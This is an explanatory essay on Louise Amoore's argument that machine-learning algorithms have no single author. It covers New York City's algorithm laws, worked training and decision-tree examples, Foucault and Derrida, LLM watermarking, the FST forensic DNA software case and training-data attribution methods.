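# Louise Amoore on the uncertain author of algorithms

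## The question of who writes an algorithm

Louise Amoore is a professor of political geography at Durham University. She studies borders and security, and how both change when governments rely on computers to make decisions. Her book *Cloud Ethics* (2020) is about machine-learning algorithms, which learn from examples how to sort or predict things, while older software follows rules that somebody wrote down. Its cases are surgical robots, border checks and police monitoring of protests. Much of the literature on the ethics of such systems is about how to open them to inspection, so that outsiders can find the fault and name the person responsible. Amoore doubts that anyone can do this completely. She argues that neither people nor algorithms can fully explain how they came to act, and she wants an ethics that starts from the partial accounts they can give.

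In Chapter 3 of the book, "The Uncertain Author: Writing and Attribution", Amoore argues that a machine-learning algorithm comes from many people, a great deal of data and repeated rounds of training, so nobody can trace its harms to one author or to the source code that programmers write. She draws on literary theory, chiefly the work of Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida, who questioned how far an author governs a text. The chapter uses "attribution" both for crediting a poem to a poet and for a risk-scoring system's assignment of a score to a traveller.

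### New York's bill

Amoore begins the chapter with a proposed law, as Erin McElroy notes in a review for *Society and Space*. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies use. The NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* reproduces the official summary. The bill covered agencies whose algorithms "target services, impose penalties, or police persons". It would have required them to publish the source code, and to run data submitted by the public through the system and return the output.

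Vacca said the inspiration was an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants for risk, according to Route Fifty's *New York City moves to create accountability for algorithms* (2017). Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017) reports that Vacca also pointed to possible uses in New York City, including high school selection, the allocation of police resources, fire protection and eligibility for benefits.

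The committee heard testimony on 16 October. Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice* describes a docket full of public defenders, civil-liberties and open-data advocates, and privacy researchers, all pressing for the bill. The New York Civil Liberties Union, one of the supporters, argued that agencies had taken on more work, often without more money, and had turned to algorithms to clear backlogs and cut out guesswork. The city's Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications testified against the bill. Route Fifty reported that the city's objections concerned privacy and security. Industry trade groups also opposed the bill.

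The objectors largely won. On 7 December the committee amended the bill, and four days later the full Council passed it. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018. The final text, in New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), contains no duty to publish source code and no duty to run anyone's data. It set up a task force, which the mayor was to appoint and which had 18 months to make recommendations on:

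- which systems any new procedures should cover
- how a person could request and receive an explanation of a decision
- how the city could find out whether a system falls harder on people of a particular race, age, sex or other protected group
- what to do for people whom such a system has harmed
- what to tell the public about how each system works
- whether the city could archive its systems together with their data

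The law did not require agencies to follow the advice or to disclose proprietary information. According to a fiscal statement in the New York City Council's minutes (2017), the exercise would cost nothing because the city would use existing resources.

Legally, this was a much weaker measure than Vacca's original bill, but in one respect it reflected a better understanding of machine learning. Its item on archiving mentions the "data used to determine predictive relationships", meaning the data from which a model has learned. The original bill's publication requirement did not cover that data.

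In November 2019 the task force recommended that the city build up its expertise, widen public discussion and formally put somebody in charge of managing these systems. The recommendations were general, and the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) itself described them as advisory. Two months later the NYCLU testified again before the technology committee. *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz* (2020) calls disclosure by the agencies "long overdue" and gives qualified support to a successor bill. Council Member Peter Koo had introduced that bill in November 2019, as BetaNYC's *Council Member Peter Koo Introduces Bill to Require Reporting* (2019) announced. It called for annual reporting and became Local Law 35 of 2022.

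That reporting duty is what remains of Vacca's project in 2026. Agencies must report every year on the algorithmic tools they use, and the city publishes the results. The law exempts basic tools such as calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets, as well as software for purely internal business such as ordering office supplies, according to the civic-technology group BetaNYC (2021). The law does not require anyone to publish source code. In October 2024, the Council held a hearing on proposals to go further by creating an Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity and a central list of approved AI tools (citymeetings.nyc, 2024).

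In 2021, Amoore discussed similar measures, the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam, when she replied to her critics in a review forum that Dwyer and O'Grady introduced. She wrote that such steps are important but still fall short of what is needed. She has not commented on New York's annual list, but it is also a register, so the same verdict would presumably apply.

Emily Gilbert, a geographer writing in the same forum, is harsher about the 2017 bill. She reads Amoore as showing that strategies like it rest on a misunderstanding of how algorithms work and so cannot deliver accountability. This criticism is fair to the duty to publish source code, but it leaves out the duty to run the public's data, which had nothing to do with reading code. The difference matters because of where a trained model stores what it has learned.

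### What programmers type and what training produces

A machine-learning system has source code like any other program, but it also has weights, the learned numbers that determine how inputs become outputs. A model with a single weight can show how the two differ.

Suppose the model predicts y = w·x, where x is the input, y the output and w the weight. The weight starts at 0.50. For an input of 2 the model outputs 1.0, but the right answer, which some person has supplied, is 0.8. The error is therefore 0.2. The training program next calculates the gradient, a measure of how the model's failure changes as the weight changes. If half the squared error is the measure of failure, the gradient is the error times the input, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. It is positive, which means that a smaller weight would do better. The program then lowers the weight by a fraction of the gradient. That fraction is the learning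 rate, and here a programmer has set it at 0.1:

w = 0.50 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.46

Training produced the new weight of 0.46; no engineer typed it in. With this weight, the model outputs 0.92 for the same input, which reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.12. Another step on the same example takes the weight to 0.436, and further steps bring it closer to 0.40, where the output is exactly right. Real training does this with many examples and weights. In *Thinking with Algorithms*, her introduction to a journal issue on the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, Amoore notes that image-recognition networks have many millions of such parameters, more than their designers can meaningfully observe. She also borrows the theorist Luciana Parisi's description of machine learning as programming in reverse, where the desired output is given and the task is to find the algorithm that produces it.

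If the person who supplied the answer had instead put the right output at 0.6, the error would be 0.4, the gradient 0.8 and the new weight 0.42. The model would behave differently from then on, but an auditor who compared the source code of the two versions would find it identical.

The programmers still matter a good deal. They chose the form y = w·x, which can only produce a straight line through zero, whatever the data look like. They also chose the starting value, the learning rate and the measure of failure. A critic could find all these choices in the source code and object to them. But the critic could not get the number 0.46 from the source code, or learn from it why the number is not 0.42.

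Vacca's other duty would have worked better here. Anyone who submitted the input 2 to the finished model would get back 0.92, and could divide 0.92 by 2 to find the weight. This calculation does not work on a model with millions of weights, but a member of the public could still submit two records that differ only in, say, postcode and see whether the scores differ. This tests the code and the weights together, so Amoore's objection to reading source code does not apply. A bill that kept only this duty would have been much harder to dismiss on her grounds.

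### Who and what contributes

Amoore wants critics of a racist policing algorithm to locate "the multiple and dispersed acts of writing" that made it possible, rather than look for one racist author. McElroy quotes this phrase from page 94. The contributors to a typical deployed model are not hard to name.

| Contributor | What they supply | Would published source code show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | The form of the model and the training procedure | Yes |
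| Authors of reused libraries | Ready-made routines that the programmers call on | In part: the code names the library, but its text is elsewhere |
| People recorded in the data | Traces of what they did and of what others decided about them | No |
| Labellers | The answers that training treats as right | No |
| Whoever sets the threshold | The score at which an output leads to action | Only if somebody typed the threshold into the code |
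| Users | New data for later retraining | No |

Amoore is most interested in the contributors who appear in the data, none of whom agreed to help write the algorithm and most of whom will never know that they did. In a public conversation, UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, she gave the example of a British police force that uses an algorithm to help decide whether to hold or release someone after an arrest. The algorithm draws on tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier decisions and their outcomes, so data left by the people in those cases now affects what happens to a stranger. She sees the same link between an applicant who gets a visa and a later one who does not.

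Thresholds are more ordinary and easily forgotten. Amoore imagines a facial recognition system that scans a crowd of protesters and returns a score such as 0.67. A protester becomes a suspect only if somebody has decided that 0.67 is high enough. That decision may be recorded in a configuration file or an operating manual, and a police officer with no knowledge of programming can make it.

Jeffery (2021), in a review of *Cloud Ethics*, adds that the list of contributors tends to grow, because a model may incorporate other algorithms with their own creators and data. Jeffery concludes that no individual human can be responsible for a given algorithm's effects. But a long list of contributors shows only that no one person made the whole algorithm. It does not settle whether one of them, or the organisation that put the model to use, should answer for it, which philosophers have long discussed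 as the problem of many hands.

Gilbert's remark that the authorship of the code is "impossible to determine" is also too strong, since source code is the part of the system where authorship is easiest to establish. Till Straube, another contributor to the forum, mentions the "blame" command in Git, the software programmers commonly use to track shared work. The command names the author of any given line. There is no comparable record for a model's weights, each of which may have been influenced by every example in the training data.

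Accounts of the book tend to misdescribe what users do, because using an algorithm does not always change it. Jeffery writes that algorithms go on evolving in action, "adjusting their weights" as they meet new data. Amoore spoke in much the same way at the UNSW event, of a process that learns from every engagement with the public. Some systems do work like this, such as recommendation engines that update themselves more or less continuously, but many deployed models change only when somebody retrains or updates them. In use, the small model above just multiplies its input by 0.46. Given an input of 3, it returns 1.38, and the weight stays at 0.46 because the correcting step runs only in training. A chatbot that picks up on something its user wrote ten minutes earlier need not have changed either, since the earlier message is part of its input.

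So users mostly contribute indirectly and after a delay. The operator stores records of what they did, decides which to keep, trains a new version and releases it. This is compatible with Amoore's idea that an algorithm has many contributors, but not with the picture of a text that rewrites itself at every reading, at least for models of this kind. In practice, this means an investigator can ask to see the definite version in service on any given day.

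Amoore's central claim is that writing an algorithm involves more than writing its code. On page 88, in the passage that McElroy quotes, she writes that "scrutinizing the source code" would be an insufficient response to an algorithm's violence and injustice, because "the act of writing these algorithms substantially exceeds that source code". She adds that the writing extends into the scattered data that gather around all of us.

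## The argument from literary theory

Amoore defends this claim with literary theory. Since the 1960s, critics and philosophers have argued over whether a text gets its meaning from the person who wrote it. Amoore sides with those who think it does not, and she extends their case from novels to algorithms. Put in order, the passages that reviewers report from the chapter give an argument in five steps:

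1. Writing an algorithm involves more than writing its source code (page 88).
2. An author is not the natural source of a text's meaning. "Author" is a role that a culture gives to certain writers. Amoore takes this from Foucault.
3. Writing always escapes its author, so nobody can step back from an algorithm to its source code and find its meaning there. Dwyer places this step, which draws on Derrida, on page 95.
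4. Novelists and scientists both reach forks where they have to choose on partial knowledge and could choose otherwise (page 98).
5. Ethics and politics therefore lie in the "act of writing itself" (page 87), at the many places where it goes on (page 94) and at its forks (page 98). A search for an origin will miss them.

The first step can be shown without literary theory, by training a single weight. All the later steps depend on how closely an algorithm resembles a text.

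### Foucault on what authors are for

In 1968 the critic Roland Barthes published "The Death of the Author", in which he called writing "the destruction of every voice, of every origin". Foucault (1969) replied in *What is an author?*, a lecture to the French Society of Philosophy, that it was not enough to keep announcing the author's disappearance. He wanted to know what people had been using authors' names for, and what gap their disappearance would leave. *Foucault on the ‘Question of the Author’* treats Barthes's essay as the chief context of the lecture.

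His term for this use is the author function: the role an author's name plays in grouping texts, limiting their meaning and fixing who answers for them. Only some texts have it. A private letter has a signer and a contract has a guarantor, Foucault said, but neither has an author. He picked out four features:

- Law and institutions attach authors to texts. Leaving aside mythical and sacred figures, texts began to have authors when authorities could punish someone for them. Ownership came later, with the copyright rules of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.
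- The function changes with the period and the kind of text. Medieval readers accepted stories and epics without asking who wrote them, but they took a medical claim as true only if it came with a name such as Hippocrates. In the seventeenth or eighteenth century the two kinds of text changed places.
- People construct authors by following rules. To decide which books really belonged to one writer, Saint Jerome threw out any that were worse than the rest, contradicted their doctrine, differed in style or mentioned events after the writer's death. Foucault thought modern critics still defined authors in much the same way.
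- An author is not simply one real individual. In a mathematical treatise, the "I" of the preface is a particular person who finished a job at a certain time and place. The "I" of "I suppose", in the middle of a proof, could be anyone who accepts the same axioms.

Foucault also called the author "the principle of thrift in the proliferation of meaning", because readers use the author's name to rule out interpretations. This reverses the usual picture of the author as a genius who produces abundant meanings. A programmer's name could serve the same purpose after an algorithm does harm. Once a newspaper has found the engineer who wrote the offending line of code, it can stop investigating without asking about the arrest records, the labels or the threshold.

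### Derrida on writing without its writer

In his lecture "Signature Event Context" (1971), Derrida argued that marks count as writing only if they can work without the writer present. A shopping list still works when the person who wrote it has left the house, and a letter remains readable after both its writer and its recipient have died. Writing can therefore also work in settings the writer never imagined, where the writer's intention cannot control what it comes to mean. Derrida accepted that writers have intentions, but denied that an intention can govern every later use of a text.

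This applies well to what happens to an algorithm after it is built. An engineer can leave the company, and the model will go on producing scores. Another agency can buy it and use it on people the engineer never had in mind.

Derrida's support for the third step, as Dwyer reports it, is less clear. Source code does not reveal a model's behaviour, because the weights come from training, and this would be true even if the engineer's intentions governed every later use. Derrida's point concerns those later uses and would hold even for an old-fashioned program whose rules are all in the code, so Amoore needs both points and neither proves the other.

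She also adapts Derrida's best-known phrase, "il n'y a pas de hors-texte", roughly "there is no outside-text", into the claim that there is no outside to the algorithm. She means that nobody can judge an algorithm from outside it, because algorithms form through everyone's attributes, including the judge's. In *Louise Amoore*, a review in German, Maschewski and Nosthoff (2021) object that the parallel risks equating two kinds of uncertainty. For Derrida, nobody can anticipate what escapes the writer. An algorithm deals in probabilities, which are already a way of anticipating, as when the facial recognition system's score of 0.67 expresses uncertainty as a number.

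### A thousand dead authors

In 2016 a Google research group on natural language understanding began to train a neural network on the works of 1,000 dead authors, among them Shakespeare, Defoe, Melville and Woolf. Amoore describes the experiment in her introduction to the journal issue on Hayles. Given a sentence from a book and what it had learned of the author's style and "personality", the model had to predict what that author would most likely write next. In Amoore's account, the network grouped the works by patterns in the text and defined each group by a set of attributes, which it could then apply to texts it had not seen before. It would continue the line "who's there?" differently depending on the author.

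Oddly, given Foucault's account of the author's disappearance, the experiment still needs an author, because the prediction depends on who is supposed to be writing. But this author is a set of regularities in a body of work, which is close to what Jerome looked for when he tested for consistent style. Google automated that part of the author function but left out the part that makes someone responsible for the text.

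McElroy reports that the chapter uses the experiment to show how a writer's language keeps multiplying in unexpected ways after the writer's death. Hilary Mantel's 2017 BBC Reith Lecture, "The Day Is for the Living", is probably part of this argument too. Guha, in *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, lists it among Amoore's literary tools without explaining its role. Mantel, a historical novelist, argued in the lecture that the living interpret the dead, who can no longer speak for themselves. A model that continues Melville's sentences does something comparable, though it has no view about Melville.

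Amoore is more interested in the living. Google's researchers called the project "an early step towards better understanding intent", and Amoore accepts that description. In her view, many current algorithms use the attributes of a cluster of data to infer what somebody in it is about to do, such as vote a certain way, commit fraud, buy life insurance or stream a particular video. She thinks the content of the data matters less than the future that the algorithm infers from it. On page 89 of the chapter, which Thornton quotes, she describes language algorithms as "inferring future worlds from their exposure to text".

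Amoore moves rather quickly from one sense of "intent" to another. To people who build language software, the word usually means what a user wants from a request, such as a train time or a restaurant booking. Inferring that is very different from deciding that a person intends to commit fraud. But the same technique is used for both, as she says, because in each case a program learns attributes from past examples and looks for them in a new one.

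The security uses are worse than the literary one, however, in two ways. First, the model's picture of Melville comes from his own books, whereas a traveller's risk score comes largely from other people's records. Second, a researcher can check a prediction about Melville against the sentence he wrote next, but if border officers turn a traveller away because of a score, they will never find out what the traveller would have done.

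### Forks and silences

Amoore uses the novelist John Fowles to look at writing before it is finished. In *Notes on an Unfinished Novel*, Fowles (1969) wrote about a book he was still working on, provisionally titled *The French Lieutenant's Woman*. The published novel has more than one ending, so readers can see a place where the story could have gone another way, which most novels hide. Amoore calls such places forks, and writes that in science, as in literature, a fork is "taken with partial knowledge and in the face of profound uncertainty" (p. 98).

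In her reply to the reviewers, Amoore gives the branching points of a random forest as an example. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts a record through a series of tests, and the forest combines the trees' results. The training program selects the tests and their cut-off points, and it trains each tree on a different random sample of the data.

Suppose a tree is learning to flag air travellers by how many days ahead they booked. In its sample, the two travellers marked as suspicious booked 1 and 3 days ahead, and the two marked as harmless booked 9 and 20 days ahead. A common rule puts the cut-off halfway between the nearest members of the two groups, so here it falls at 6 days:

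(3 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6

If the random draw had missed the traveller who booked 9 days ahead, the nearest harmless booking would have been the one at 20 days, and the cut-off would have moved:

(3 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11.5

The first tree classifies somebody who books 8 days ahead as harmless, while the second flags them. A forest uses many trees partly to even out such accidents, but each fork in each tree could still have been different.

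The example also shows that "fork" covers different things. People decided to use booking dates, to accept the earlier labels of "suspicious" and to act on the result. They can later give reasons for those decisions, as a novelist can for a choice at a fork. The cut-off of 6 was not a person's decision, and the only explanation for it is the training program's rule and the sample it drew. So a critic who follows Amoore's advice and studies the forks will sometimes find a data set and a random draw, and sometimes an identifiable official.

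Fowles also valued silence, meaning what a writer leaves out. On page 100, as Thornton reports, Amoore takes up his idea that gaps "oblige the reader to help form the text". On page 103 she sets out to find ways to "enter the breaches in the writing" of an algorithm. She calls this fabulation, or storytelling, and it involves imagining what other results the algorithm could have produced for the same people.

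Pip Thornton, a scholar at the University of Edinburgh who studies how companies make money from online language, doubts that silence carries over from literature to algorithms. A muted video call or an idle Alexa gives an algorithm nothing to work on and earns its owner nothing. Generative AI raises a further difficulty, which Shah (2026) describes in *What is a digital author?* For such systems, Shah points out, "a missing data set is not a deterrent to the production of meaning", because they predict what the missing data might be from patterns in similar systems. A generative model can therefore fill the kind of gap that Fowles leaves for the reader, and the reader may not know that there was one. For this reason, Shah thinks that concealment now defines the author function.

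### Where an algorithm stops resembling a text

Dwyer asks what computation does that is "not just writing". One answer, from Maschewski and Nosthoff, is that a written text is open to many readings, while an algorithm forces an output. Readers can disagree about *Hamlet* for four centuries without having to settle the matter. A predictive policing system has to return something a police force can act on, even when the data support several conclusions.

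Amoore would hardly dispute this. She complains on page 80 that algorithms reduce "the multiplicity of potential futures to a single output", and she is interested in forks because she wants to recover the futures that the output excludes. Algorithms also still require some reading, since an officer has to decide what a score of 0.67 means. But the person the score describes may never see it, let alone offer a rival interpretation. The comparison with literature therefore fits how people make algorithms much better than how institutions use them.

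Maschewski and Nosthoff add that intentions can be clear. Facebook, they argue, programs its newsfeed to keep users active and to gather as much data about them as possible. Many engineers and billions of clicks may have shaped how the newsfeed behaves, but that does not make the company's purpose ambiguous. This counts against an ethics that attends to the many sources of an algorithm's writing but overlooks what its owner wanted from it, though not against Derrida, who allowed for intentions.

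Thornton makes a related criticism in Foucault's own terms. Foucault told his audience to locate the space left empty by the author's disappearance and to see what happens there. Thornton argues that capital has filled that space in the digital economy. Google sells advertising against words, so the price of a word depends on how well it has drawn an audience before, and its meaning comes to matter less than the money it earns. In *Algorithmic Authorship and Its Discontents*, Ciorogar (2026) likewise urges scholars to study authorship as a global cultural and economic system that includes many kinds of institutions and practices. Foucault himself expected the author function to disappear, but he thought it "pure romanticism" to imagine that texts would then circulate freely, and he predicted that some other system of constraint would take over.

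### Answering for a text that nobody authored

Foucault's history suggests that someone can be made to answer for an algorithm even if it has no single origin. On his account, the threat of punishment came before any inquiry into where texts came from, and it helped turn writers into authors. Institutions decided who answered for a text, and they can make a similar decision about an algorithm without knowing the source of every weight. Foucault's example of a contract is a better model here than the novel. A contract's guarantor has to pay even if the wording comes from a template that dozens of lawyers have altered over the years.

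Such decisions can still be unfair. The authorities who first punished authors were looking for blasphemy and sedition, and a company could choose a junior engineer to take the blame. The "blame" command that Straube mentions carries the same risk, since the person it names may only have corrected a spelling mistake or followed an order. A company could keep equally detailed records of who chose the training data and who approved the release, and those names would often matter more.

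Philosophers and literary scholars who write about language models also tend to separate authorship from responsibility. Räz (2024), in *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, defines an author as whatever entity produced the relevant aspects of a text without merely reproducing them. This definition requires neither a mind nor intentions, so a language model can meet it. Räz adds that the provider may still be morally responsible for the output. The same split appears in older cases, such as when a president signs an executive order that someone else probably wrote, and the signature gives the order its force.

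Räz mainly discusses watermarking, which lets a company attach its name to a text with no single human author. In a simple version, a secret rule uses each word the model writes to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model must choose its next word from the green half. A writer who doesn't know the rule will use red words about half the time. The chance of such a writer producing 20 words in a row without a red one is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so a long run of green words suggests that the model wrote the text. The test can show which company ran the model, but not whose books the model learned from. Räz worries that because only the company knows the rule, a private firm would have a great deal of power to decide who counts as an author.

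Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, start from nearly the same premises as Amoore. Drawing on Foucault, Barthes and Hayles, they argue that creativity has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, and that the idea of the solitary author hides this. But they conclude that identifiable people must remain answerable for what AI systems produce, even when many people contribute and the technology is opaque. They consider it a category mistake to call the system itself an author, because it cannot be held to account or justify itself to anyone. Maschewski and Nosthoff fear that talk of the death of the author will suit technology companies, which have spent years avoiding responsibility by insisting that their algorithms are proprietary. Uebel and Hamamra's position offers such companies little help, because it still holds people responsible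 when authorship is scattered.

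## What opening the code and tracing the data have shown

Two of Amoore's claims can be checked. One is that people who read an algorithm's source code will miss the harm it does. The other is that a model's data come from so many places that nobody can trace what each of them contributed. On pages 95 and 96 of the chapter, Amoore herself discusses a court case that bears on the claim about source code.

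### United States v. Kevin Johnson

Police found a pistol and a revolver hidden in socks beside the refrigerator in the Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying with his ex-girlfriend. Federal prosecutors charged him with gun possession. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that New York City's crime lab, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, analysed DNA from both guns with its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The lab's staff had invented FST, and software consultants had programmed it. It was meant for mixtures of several people's DNA, some of which analysts used to dismiss as hopelessly ambiguous.

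FST returned the number 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. These numbers are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here the prosecution's hypothesis was that Johnson had contributed to the mixture, and the defence's was that only other people had:

LR = P(evidence, if Johnson contributed) ÷ P(evidence, if he did not)

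So the lab's results for the first gun were 156 times as probable if Johnson's DNA was in the mixture as if it was not. The odds that his DNA was there also depend on everything else known about the case. The two figures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica's wording comes close to confusing them. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, the lab's results would raise the probability that his DNA was there to only about 13%. If the other evidence made the odds even, the results would raise it to more than 99%.

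The lab used FST in about 1,350 cases from 2011 until it phased the program out at the start of 2017. When defence lawyers asked for the source code, the lab refused, saying it was proprietary. In 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni, who was hearing Johnson's case, became the first judge to order the lab to hand it over. She found the code relevant at least to a pretrial hearing on whether to admit expert testimony, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Her order barred the defence from sharing what it found. She lifted that restriction at ProPublica's request in October 2017, the same week Vacca's committee took testimony on his bill.

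### The function that dropped evidence

FST compares DNA at 15 locations on the genome where people carry different variants. It calculates a likelihood ratio for each location and multiplies the ratios together, assuming that the locations vary independently. The lab described a combined ratio between 1 and 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, 10 to 100 as "moderate", 100 to 1,000 as "strong" and anything higher as "very strong". A ratio below 1 supports the defence.

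Take an invented case with only three locations:

10 × 5 × 0.1 = 5

This is limited support. The third location favours the defence, since the evidence there is ten times as probable if the suspect did not contribute. If the program leaves that location out, the total rises to 50 and the label becomes "moderate". If it leaves out the first location instead, the total falls to 0.5, which favours the defence.

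Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who examined the code for Johnson's defence, found a function that makes the program ignore some locations. For each location, the function adds up the frequencies of the variants in the evidence. If the total reaches 97% in any one of four reference populations, the program ignores that location. For example, if the evidence contains three variants that make up 45%, 30% and 23% of those in one population, the total is 98% and the program ignores the location. A suspect who carries one of the rare variants in the other 2% would then lose a good argument for exclusion.

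The function appears to have been a workaround for frequencies that added up to more than 100%. That should never happen, but in FST it sometimes did, for instance because of contamination or because the program set a minimum frequency for rare variants. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues reconstruct how the function was added in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. FST went into service in April 2011, and the lab took it offline almost at once to repair it. The lab added the function and had the program running again by that summer, but did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. An assistant director later swore that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so needed no approval.

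The lab also did not repeat its full validation study. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* that it compared the old and new versions on twelve samples, only two of which lost a location. That check was too small to show how often the function would matter.

Matthews and colleagues, whose team included Adams and staff from two New York public-defender organisations, did a larger test. They ran FST on 439 mixtures from the lab's original validation study, whose true contributors were known, with the function switched on and then off. The function dropped at least one location in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%. They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to any of them.

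| | True contributors | Non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,245 | 28,000 |
| Verbal label changed | 36 (2.9%) | 115 (0.4%) |
| Share changed where a ratio lay between 0.001 and 1,000 | 17.5% | 39.1% |
| Moved from the right side of 1 to the wrong side | 3 | 4 |
| Moved from the wrong side of 1 to the right side | 1 | 5 |

The third row matters because most of the ratios were so large or so small that losing a location could not change the label. Where the evidence was closer to balanced, the function changed the label quite often.

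The function's effect on innocent people is less clear than some accounts suggest. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) quotes a description of the flaw as tending to "overestimate the likelihood of guilt". Matthews and colleagues also write that the function skewed results towards false inclusion. Their evidence is a plot of all four ratios that FST calculates for each comparison, one per reference population. But the lab reported only the lowest of the four, and on that measure there were 23 false inclusions with the function and 23 without it. Five non-contributors moved into inclusion, four from exclusion and one from a ratio of exactly 1, and five moved out. (The paper's text gives five in and four out, but its table supports the numbers here.) Of the 115 changes of label, 73 were away from inclusion.

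So the test gives little support to the idea that FST was systematically biased against the innocent. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defence, and blame "sloppy fixes" instead. The lab dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic, but that is hard to accept when the function discarded evidence in nearly a quarter of the lab's own test mixtures. A balance across thousands of comparisons also doesn't help a defendant whom the function disadvantaged, especially one who has no way of knowing that the program dropped anything.

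### How far the code led

Guha's review of *Cloud Ethics* presents the Johnson case differently. According to Guha, Amoore uses it to show that an analysis of the source code "did not reveal any racial prejudice", because the algorithm is constantly modifying and adjusting itself. If that is her argument, FST is a poor example. Neither ProPublica nor Matthews and colleagues describe a search for racial prejudice, so its absence from their findings proves very little. FST also did not learn from the cases it processed. People at the lab chose to change it in 2011, adding a few dozen lines that an outside expert could read.

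Reading the code was therefore useful, and probably necessary. Someone who could only run the program would have received a ratio for each mixture, with no sign that a location was missing and no version without the function for comparison. Adams found the function by reading the code, but Matthews and colleagues measured its effects by running the program, and the account of who had made the change, and when, came from freedom-of-information requests and litigation. Defence lawyers seem to have learned to ask for more than a chance to read the code. In a dispute over TrueAllele, a competing program, they pressed for an electronic copy that they could run and test, and The Markup reports that they got it.

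One state judge excluded FST evidence without relying on the program's code. He did so in two cases in 2014, two years before Caproni's order, and in two more in October 2017. He doubted that scientists in the field accepted the program and noted that no other lab had adopted it.

Amoore is on firmer ground when she writes of the "iterative and heterogenous writing of a likelihood ratio", a phrase that Guha quotes from page 96. Even with the hidden function removed, much of what determined Johnson's 156 and 66 million lay outside the program's logic:

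- The lab estimated how common each variant is in New York by testing bodies in the city morgue.
- It sorted people into four groups, labelled Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic, sometimes by their own description and sometimes by the lab's.
- An analyst had to estimate how many people had contributed to a mixture, and nobody can know for certain how many people have handled a gun.
- Each hypothesis had to include other contributors, known or unknown, besides the suspect.

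A search for racial bias would also have to begin with these choices. Most software of this kind assumes that the contributors to a mixture are unrelated and belong to the same ethnic group. Matthews and colleagues mention an assault by a group of Hasidic men, in which critics questioned whether such a program could tell apart members of a community whose families are more closely related than most. The resulting ratio could be less reliable for them than for other people even if nobody wrote prejudice into the code.

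But the code does show where some of these choices enter. The hidden function goes through a list of ethnic groups, looks up a table of frequencies for each and stops when one total reaches 0.97. An auditor who reads this learns that somebody typed in the threshold, and which table to ask for next. The FST case is consistent with Amoore's claim on page 88 that scrutinising source code is "insufficient", since the frequencies are stored outside the code. But it counts against any suggestion that scrutinising the code leads away from the data, because here it led to them.

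Nobody can check the exact value of a likelihood ratio against a correct answer. With a laboratory mixture, a scientist knows who contributed and can check whether the ratio falls on the right side of 1, but not whether it should have been 156 rather than 90. Courts must rely on the quality of the model and the software, as Matthews and colleagues point out, and on the analysts who present the result.

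Pullen-Blasnik, Eyal and Weissenbach used interviews and court hearings to study the arrival of a DNA-profiling program in a forensics lab. They found that analysts sometimes presented the program as merely a tool and sometimes as indispensable statistical backing for their conclusions. This is awkward for a defendant, who may question the analyst and be referred to the software, then question the software and be told that the analyst made the decision.

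### Tracing an output to its data

Adams found FST's threshold in its code. A trained model may have an equivalent threshold somewhere in its weights that no programmer wrote, so an investigator would have to ask which data produced it. Jeffery writes of the "untraceable facets" of such algorithms. But Amoore's position requires some tracing to be possible, since she asks critics to locate the dispersed acts of writing behind a policing algorithm.

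Training-data attribution methods estimate or find which training examples a model's output depends on or repeats. The most direct approach is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes. You can do this by hand with the one-weight model y = w·x.

Suppose a police force trains it on 1,000 records, all with an input of 2. In the 500 records from the north of the city the right answer is given as 0.8, and in the 500 from the south as 1.4. Training settles on the weight that fits the average answer, 1.1, so w = 1.1 ÷ 2 = 0.55. For a new person with an input of 3, the model outputs 1.65. The investigator now retrains it twice:

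- Without one southern record, the output is 1.64955, a fall of 0.00045.
- Without all 500 southern records, the output is 1.20, a fall of 0.45.

No single southern record changes the score much, and in this sense its authorship is dispersed. But the southern records as a group raise the score by more than a third. If officers in the south recorded things differently, or looked for different offences, an investigator could discover this and measure its effect without identifying one decisive record. For most public purposes, this would be more useful than finding such a record.

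Retraining a large language model for every example it has seen would take an impossible amount of computation, so researchers use substitutes. Influence functions use the model's gradients to estimate how an output would change if an example counted for slightly less. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average an example's effect over the different combinations of data it could have joined. This averaging addresses a problem that also appears in the police example, where the 500 separate falls of 0.00045 add up to only half the fall from removing the records together.

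Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, judge that attribution for language models is "still largely unsolved". They put this down partly to major technical difficulties and partly to commercial services not disclosing their training data.

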